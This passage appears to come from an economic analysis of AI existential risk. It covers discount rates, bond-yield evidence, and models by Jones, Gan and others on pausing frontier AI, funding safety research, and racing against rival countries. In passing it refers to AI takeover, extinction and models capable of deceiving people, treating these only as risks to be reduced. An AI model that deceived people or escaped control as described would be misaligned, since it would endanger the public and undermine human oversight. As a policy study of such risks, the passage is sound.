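The result reverses if AI also reduces mortality, because longer lives lower the effective discount rate. In the example where Jones's cutoff reaches 91%, the rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. At those rates, a permanent stream of well-being at the ceiling of 7 is worth about 1,270 without AI and 14,000 with it. Even if the singularity and the longer lives came 20 years late, the cutoff would still be 90%.

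At more ordinary discount rates, the argument from health weakens quickly as the rate rises. If AI halves mortality and raises growth to 10% after 20 years, the cutoff is 47% at a rate of 1%, 21% at 2% and 6% at 5%. Bostrom's cutoffs also fell sharply when he discounted at 3%. Someone who wants to justify AI by its eventual cures therefore needs a low discount rate, but a very low rate makes the argument from income almost worthless.

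### When growth comes first

Impatience has the opposite effect if AI makes people rich now and kills them later. As an earlier calculation showed, a planner may then accept certain extinction if it is far enough away. In Growiec and Prettner's results, the acceptable date depends strongly on the discount rate. The table gives the earliest extinction date the planner would accept, in years after an AI takeover that raises growth to 30%.

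| Discount rate | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 267 years | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 85 years | 613 years |
| 3% | 42 years | 196 years |
| 5% | 30 years | 118 years |

Without discounting, the planner would never accept the deal, since it trades an endless future for a finite one. Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that increases as AI makes the economy richer. In that case they call time preference a "double-edged sword", because it reduces the weight of both the later danger and the later growth. A high discount rate therefore favours whichever plan puts the benefits first, and isn't in itself an argument for or against AI.

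### Is it right to discount well-being?

Many philosophers reject pure time preference. Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less just because they come later. When someone is born seems no better a reason to ignore their suffering than where they are born. At a 2% rate of pure time preference, one death today counts as much as about 22,000 deaths 500 years from now, which is hard to defend.

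But if the rate is exactly zero and humanity could last forever, total welfare may be infinite with or without AI, and the planner can't compare the two. One compromise is to discount only for the chance that nobody will be alive. In climate economics, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year for this reason. William Nordhaus used 1.5% so that his model would match the returns investors actually earn. In Jones's model with gamma = 2, a stable population and a 20-year lag, Stern's rate gives a cutoff of 0.4% and Nordhaus's gives 2.2%.

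Economists who prefer market evidence argue that a government should respect the choices people make with their own money. But different markets imply different rates. Suppose that safe bonds pay 2% after inflation, consumption grows at 2% and gamma is 2. The Ramsey rule then implies a pure time preference of −2%, as if people valued next year's well-being more than this year's. A better explanation is that people also save in case they lose their jobs or fall ill, which pushes down the return on safe bonds. Riskier investments pay more and would imply a higher rate.

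Market rates also come from people's decisions about their own savings, or at most their children's. People born in 200 years can't bid for bonds, so it would be a mistake to infer a moral view about them from a bond yield.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

The Ramsey rule can also show what investors expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people who expect to be much richer will save less and borrow more, which raises real interest rates (rates after inflation). With logarithmic utility, a time preference of 1% and growth of 1%, the rule gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had at the time. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. People who expect extinction also have less reason to save, so fear that AI will cause it should raise rates too.

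Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or the market was badly wrong. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were still not showing up in interest rates.

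Low interest rates are stronger evidence about expected growth than about expected danger. Suppose investors with logarithmic utility and 1% time preference are sure that growth will stay at 2% for 20 years and then jump to 10%. The real rate on a 30-year bond should be 5.7% instead of 3%, while the 10-year rate should not change. If they think this path has only a one-in-five chance, the 30-year rate rises by just 0.4 points. A 5% chance of extinction in the next few years would raise the 30-year rate by less than 0.2 points. Long-term rates could therefore barely move even if investors expected a risk that Jones's planner would reject.

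Recent evidence even points the other way. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

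In a simple version of the Ramsey framework with gamma = 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability, which is hard to believe. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. In an earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi show that bond prices can't distinguish the two, because a bond is worthless to its owner in both.

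Other models can explain falling yields without pessimism about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In his model, AI may shift wealth to owners of risky assets, while people who rely on safe bonds gain little and keep saving. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests instead that growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts against that explanation.

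The pattern may depend on which releases researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed model releases. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated what AI means for interest rates. For now, bond yields are weak evidence about when AI's gains will arrive.

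Even with a clear signal, the planner wouldn't know which r to use. If expectations of AI growth raised the real rate to 31%, 30 of those points would reflect future wealth, and the discount rate on well-being would still be 1%. A catastrophe ten years away would count for less than 5% as much as the same catastrophe today if discounted at 31%, but 90% as much if discounted at 1%.

### Which rates favour acceleration?

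The discount rate affects the decision to have AI a year sooner differently from the decision to have it at all. The next table assumes that gamma = 2, the lag is 20 years and growth is the only benefit. The middle column assumes that speeding up adds no danger, and the last column gives the most extra risk of extinction worth accepting to get AI a year sooner.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Highest AI risk at which a year's acceleration is worthwhile | Highest added risk for one year |
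|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.0% | 1 in 13,400 |
| 1% | 6.2% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 2% | 4.8% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 3% | 3.6% | 1 in 960 |
| 5% | 2.1% | 1 in 970 |

A very patient planner would refuse AI at a risk of 1%. But if AI is coming anyway and speed doesn't affect its safety, the same planner would want it sooner at any risk up to 8%. Getting AI a year sooner means losing only one year of life at today's standard if it proves fatal, while a patient planner highly values getting the distant gains a year sooner if it is safe.

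This support for acceleration disappears if moving faster adds even a little danger, because a patient planner has the most to lose from a higher chance of extinction. An impatient planner will tolerate more added danger but puts less value on gains twenty years away. A high discount rate therefore strengthens the case for acceleration mainly when the gains come quickly, and a low one strengthens it when AI will lengthen lives or when speed adds no risk.

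If we count only income gains, the choice among ordinary discount rates has a limited effect on whether to adopt AI. With a 20-year lag and gamma = 2, every rate from 1% to 5% puts the highest acceptable risk between 1.5% and 2.3%. People who disagree about which of these rates to use could still agree to reject a 3% risk.

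## What slowing down would gain and cost

Even when AI's economic gains are 20 years away, a one-year delay that doesn't reduce a 2% risk leaves Jones's planner slightly worse off. The case for slowing down therefore depends on whether people would use the time to reduce the risk.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares research on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks a pause makes more sense now, because today's models give researchers plenty to study and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

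### Finding out before committing

Extra time can help even if it doesn't make AI safer, because people may learn whether AI is dangerous before they commit to it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, in which case it has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The overall risk is 2%. With gamma = 2 and a 20-year lag, Jones's planner would only just accept that risk.

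Suppose five years of study would reveal whether AI is harmless or dangerous. The planner could then go ahead only if it were harmless, and this option is worth more than six times as much as going ahead at once. With the 20-year lag, the planner would wait up to 52 years for the answer, compared with 11 years if the gains came immediately. A test that catches only half of the dangerous cases would still justify a wait of up to 21 years with the same lag.

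The best pace of adoption depends on how people learn about a technology's risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises two earlier results. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about the risks as time passes, and gradual adoption is best. In a model by Joshua Gans, people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

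*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In its model, a company decides each period how far to scale up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it captures more of the gains than society does or ignores some of the harm. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up each period and changes as new evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

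The company remains free to go more slowly. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, any news bad enough to make it hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed outcome whatever the company knows or wants, and that it is the only such rule a regulator would never want to abandon later.

The result fits best with harms that people survive. In the model, a harmful technology does damage in every period, at whatever scale it has reached, and people survive to learn from it. Extinction would end the learning, so any learning from use about that danger has to come from systems too weak to cause it, starting with existing AI systems.

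### How much risk a year of research could remove

Safety research is the other way to use the time, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by the economist Li Gan, has the most detailed model of it. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The model covers the stretch from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The monthly hazard is

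[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

where F is the level of capability, h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early protects people from every later system. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and a year removes 64%.

This scenario assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts. *How to pace the US frontier* offers the figure "for the sake of example", and the same example supposes that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. Both figures are the group's guesses rather than estimates. Gan treats the regulation as a one-year pause and works out how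 productive safety research must be to achieve that reduction.

Gan then looks for a rule that keeps the hazard for the whole industry at or below about 4.9% a month and delays no capability by more than a year. Under the rule he proposes, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule one year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have needed half of the total needs only an eighth. The rest goes to safety research until the final system is finished in month 30.

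The table compares this rule with two cheaper ones. It gives productivity relative to the value Gan fitted to the 40% figure, and losses as shares of the value that customers get from AI services.

| Rule | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 8% | 13% | All |
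| The same rule | 100% | 2% | 13% | All |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% | 100% | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

The 69% in the second row is the lowest productivity at which the first rule keeps both promises. If productivity is below 57%, no rule can keep both. The final system would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling. Learning enough to bring that down to the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months at the fitted productivity, even with all computing power devoted to safety. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, and the deadline allows only 30.

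A risk of 8% is still far above the 2.3% that Jones's planner would accept with gamma = 2 and a 20-year lag. But if the model is rescaled so that the risk at full speed is 10%, the higher of the two survey medians, the first rule would leave a risk of about 0.6% at the same productivity. The planner would reject AI at 10% and accept it at 0.6%, so for someone who believes the surveys, a year of this kind could reverse the decision.

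A delay could be worthwhile even if safety research were much less effective than this. If the full-speed risk is 2% and growth is AI's only benefit, a year's delay is worthwhile once it removes about a fortieth of the risk. A one-year pause at the start of Gan's scenario would achieve that even if research were only a twentieth as productive as he assumes. If AI would also halve death rates after 20 years, the delay has to remove about a fifth of the risk, which requires research to be about a quarter as productive as he assumes.

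The pause has to come before the systems are very dangerous. In the simplest version of the model, the value of waiting one more month is

knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, a clear gain. It turns negative shortly before month 16 of 18, when little of the danger is left to prevent and keeping the existing model is dangerous. But early research may be less useful than assumed here. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what people learn early becomes obsolete, the best time to start a one-year pause is month nine. Even then, starting at once is only slightly worse: the risk is 30% instead of 27%.

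### How long to wait

Tom Houlden also uses his extension of Jones's model to calculate how long the best pause would be if the yearly hazard of AI fell by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. He originally found that no pause was worthwhile unless the hazard fell quickly and the planner was patient or had a utility function with low curvature. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had found locally best pauses and missed better ones. The corrected code gives non-zero pauses for some settings, so the original table probably understates how often a pause is worthwhile.

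His model has no benefit lag, and a lag can change the answer a lot. The next table applies his 10% yearly decline to Jones's one-time gamble, assuming a starting risk of 5%, gamma = 2 and no danger during the wait.

| Benefits of AI | Best wait if they begin at launch | Best wait if they begin 20 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 14 years | 23 years |
| Faster growth and half the death rate | None | 3 years |

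The lag lengthens the optimal wait in both rows, but it matters less than whether AI will also make people live longer. Someone who expects AI only to raise incomes should be willing to wait for decades, but should wait a few years at most if they also expect large health gains.

People also disagree about how fast research can reduce the risk. Amodei hopes that a year or two of research would reduce it a great deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If Lifland is right, a delay of a year or two could still be worthwhile, but it wouldn't make AI safe enough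 for a cautious planner to accept.

### Slowing the frontier while existing AI spreads

If the danger comes mainly from the most capable new systems, while growth comes from firms learning to use the systems they already have, a government could slow the development of new systems without slowing growth. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would do this by having companies stop improving their best models for a time and use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A later stage would reserve at least 70% of that power for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so that they had no reason to pass off capability research as safety work.

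Customers might not notice such a pause at first. In Gan's scenario, they normally get 45% of a company's computing power, and the total doubles every six months. If the company paused at the start and gave customers all of its computing power, the value of its services would immediately rise by about half. That value would stay higher than it would have been at full speed for 13 months. After that, the better models the company would have built without the pause would have outweighed the extra computing power. By month 18, customers would be getting less than half the value they would have had at full speed.

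The wider economy adjusts more slowly than a company's customers, so it might lose even less. Most firms still use AI lightly, and they could reorganise around today's models much as factory owners rearranged their machines around motors they already had. A pause might even encourage some firms to do this, since a hospital, for example, has little reason to redesign its procedures around today's model if a better one will replace it in six months.

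If adoption is the bottleneck, pausing frontier AI development for a year delays the eventual growth by less than a year, which makes a pause much easier to justify. The table starts from a 2% risk, with gamma = 2 and faster growth due in 20 years, and gives the risk at which a one-year pause breaks even.

| Delay to faster growth from a one-year pause | Highest risk afterwards at which the pause is worthwhile |
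|---|---|
| One year | 1.95% |
| Six months | 1.99% |
| None | 2.04% |

In the last row, the pause is worthwhile even if it makes AI slightly more dangerous, because it would delay any catastrophe by a year and nobody would lose anything by waiting.

Adoption of current models can't support growth indefinitely, though, and no good measurement exists of how much more they could deliver. To add one percentage point a year to growth for ten years, they would have to raise output by about 10%. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, an unlimited supply of all cognitive work would raise output by 19%, enough for about 17 years at that rate. Today's models can't do all cognitive work, but if they could eventually deliver a third of that gain, it would last about six years.

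The time firms need to adopt AI sets another limit. In two illustrative paths from a model of automation discussed below, adoption takes 4.4 or 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. Existing AI could therefore plausibly keep adding to growth during a pause of several years, and perhaps for a decade if adoption is slow. Growth would be modestly higher than usual, but far below the 10% a year in Jones's model.

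A longer pause would also postpone gains that only better systems can bring. With a 20-year lag, the loss from a ten-year delay is equivalent to about 150 days of life per person if growth is the only benefit, and 2.8 years if AI would also have halved death rates. Medical researchers could keep using existing AI during the pause, which would reduce the second figure by an unknown amount.

Nor does a pause freeze the danger, since criminals can go on getting more out of existing models just as hospitals can.

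### Computing power piles up during a pause

Companies may keep building data centres during a pause and then advance much faster once it ends. The AI Futures Project worries that this could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement broke down.

In Gan's model, a faster restart after a pause can lower the risk. Suppose a company pauses for a year at the start, learns nothing, and then uses its extra computing power to move as fast as it can. The year of waiting adds 0.03 to total hazard, but passing more quickly through the later, more dangerous levels removes 0.20, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 13 raises the risk, because the company is holding a more dangerous model while it waits.

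This result depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If haste makes companies careless, rushing through the most dangerous levels could be the worst way to end a pause. Gan's main rule avoids this problem by putting the extra computing power into safety instead of speed. A regulator would therefore have to keep enforcing limits after the pause, when companies had the most to gain from ignoring them.

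### The cost of adopting too fast

A government that slowed frontier AI development might be tempted to compensate by pushing firms to adopt existing AI faster. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, calculates the harm that faster adoption could do. In his model, AI eventually displaces the same number of workers at any speed, but the retraining system can handle only so many people a year. When displacement speeds up, the queue for retraining grows, wages fall in the jobs that retrained workers move into, and more people give up on finding work.

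He compares the two adoption paths above. On the slow path, displacement peaks at 2.6% of the workforce a year, which he takes as the capacity of the retraining system. The fast path is 70% shorter, which raises the peak to 8.7%. The share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8% to 26%.

Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner, so it can still be worthwhile if the gains are large enough. For faster adoption to break even, full adoption has to raise labour productivity by 7.2% when measured by welfare, or by 12% when measured by market output. The welfare threshold is lower because people who stop working get some value from the time they gain.

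Those thresholds are high for today's AI, since even the more optimistic of the two academic forecasts implies a gain of only about 7% over ten years. Levy Yeyati also subtracts from the gain what firms spend on new equipment and reorganisation, which makes the thresholds harder to reach.

His results depend on how many workers the system can retrain. With less capacity, the welfare threshold rises to 9% before falling to 7.6%, because many people then give up even on the slow path. Governments could reduce the harm from fast adoption by preparing more instructors and opening more training places beforehand.

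This suggests that the benefit lag, the time between a new capability and the growth it brings, is partly useful, because people use some of that time to find other work. A policy that forced the lag to be shorter would lose some of the gains it was meant to bring forward. None of this is an argument against letting adoption continue at its own pace.

### If rivals don't slow down

The calculation so far assumes that one planner controls all AI development. Suppose instead that a country controls only its own, and that half of a 2% risk comes from a rival that does not slow down. If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk from the first country, it removes only a twentieth of the total. That is still more than the fortieth that Jones's planner requires, but research must now remove at least a twentieth of the first country's share, twice as much as before, to justify the same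 delay.

The first country also gives up some of its lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula:

time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

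Here u is the ratio of the progress a follower borrows to the progress it makes itself. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, u is about 3.9, so the follower borrows roughly 80% of its progress. When the leader stops, the follower soon has less left to copy. A pause in one country thus slows its rival as well, so pausing is less futile than critics often suggest. But the pause can't last much more than a year before the leader loses its position.

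In Gan's simulation, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone spends a year on safety research, and to 27% if both do. The rival's participation adds little because the simulation assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, for example through a defensive intervention. If instead each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes its own development, even a two-year pause by both leaves a 79% risk.

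How a country slows down also matters. A monthly risk ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most powerful. The rival can then catch up at a high level of capability, and in the simulation this raises global risk even though the ceiling lowers the leader's own.

A country with a large lead in AI can be more careful. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis (Currie 2026), adds a second competitor to Jones's model with the dial. A leader with a large enough lead would use AI for 40 years, the same as Jones's planner with logarithmic utility. A leader with half that lead uses AI for the equivalent of 139 years to discourage its rival, and the chance of survival falls from 67% to 25%. This gives some support to moving fast early and slowing down later, although the rival can do the same.

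An agreement to pause together avoids the problem of falling behind, but growing computing power weakens it over time. If a follower secretly breaks the agreement at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it complies for two years first, it needs only 5.7 months, because by then it has much more computing power. Inspectors have less time to catch it, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's example, which uses invented values for what each country has at stake, both sides prefer to keep the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

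These durations are a problem for anyone who thinks safety needs many years of work. Lifland concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He favours legal speed limits instead. His company would lose a great deal from a long pause, though his proposals would also restrict it.

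### Delay compared with spending

Society could also pay for more safety research without slowing AI down. According to Currie, the main conclusion of Jones's 2025 paper is that if the existential risk is around 1%, it is best to spend about 2% of GDP on reducing it. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when countries gave up a similar share of income to fight a disease with a similar risk of death.

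At the US government's value of a statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $132,000 to each American, more than two years of average consumption. Society would be willing to pay far more than 2% for guaranteed safety, so the limit on spending is how far money can reduce the risk.

We can use the same units to compare spending with delay. With gamma = 2 and a 20-year lag, a year's delay is as bad for Jones's planner as giving up 2% of consumption every year for about 21 years. If the gains from AI came at once, the delay would be worse than giving up 2% forever. Spending therefore looks like a much smaller sacrifice than delay when the gains are immediate, but the difference shrinks when they come late.

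Whether spending or delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose the risk is 1% and the danger is ten years away. Spending 2% of consumption until then is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. For a danger that is due now, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.07 points. The two thresholds are close because the delay also postpones any catastrophe by a year.

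More computing power can't fully replace time. In Gan's scenario, using all of a company's computing power for safety instead of 5% multiplies the resources by 20, but safety knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast. Some of that knowledge comes from watching systems in use, which more computing power doesn't speed up. Time without resources isn't very productive either. If every chip is used to serve customers during a pause, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate.

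Gan's paper on the allocation of computing power estimates how much additional safety research could reduce risk without any delay. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the company uses that computing power for safety research, mostly early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

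Slowing down becomes more attractive as safety work takes more computing power, because each further cut in customers' share hurts them more than the last. It also becomes more attractive when customers gain little from having the most advanced system sooner. In Gan's calibration, taking computing power for extra safety work from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers if completing the final system would raise the value of customers' services by less than 34%. A long benefit lag makes such a small immediate gain more likely, since firms that need years to reorganise can't do much with a better model in its first month.
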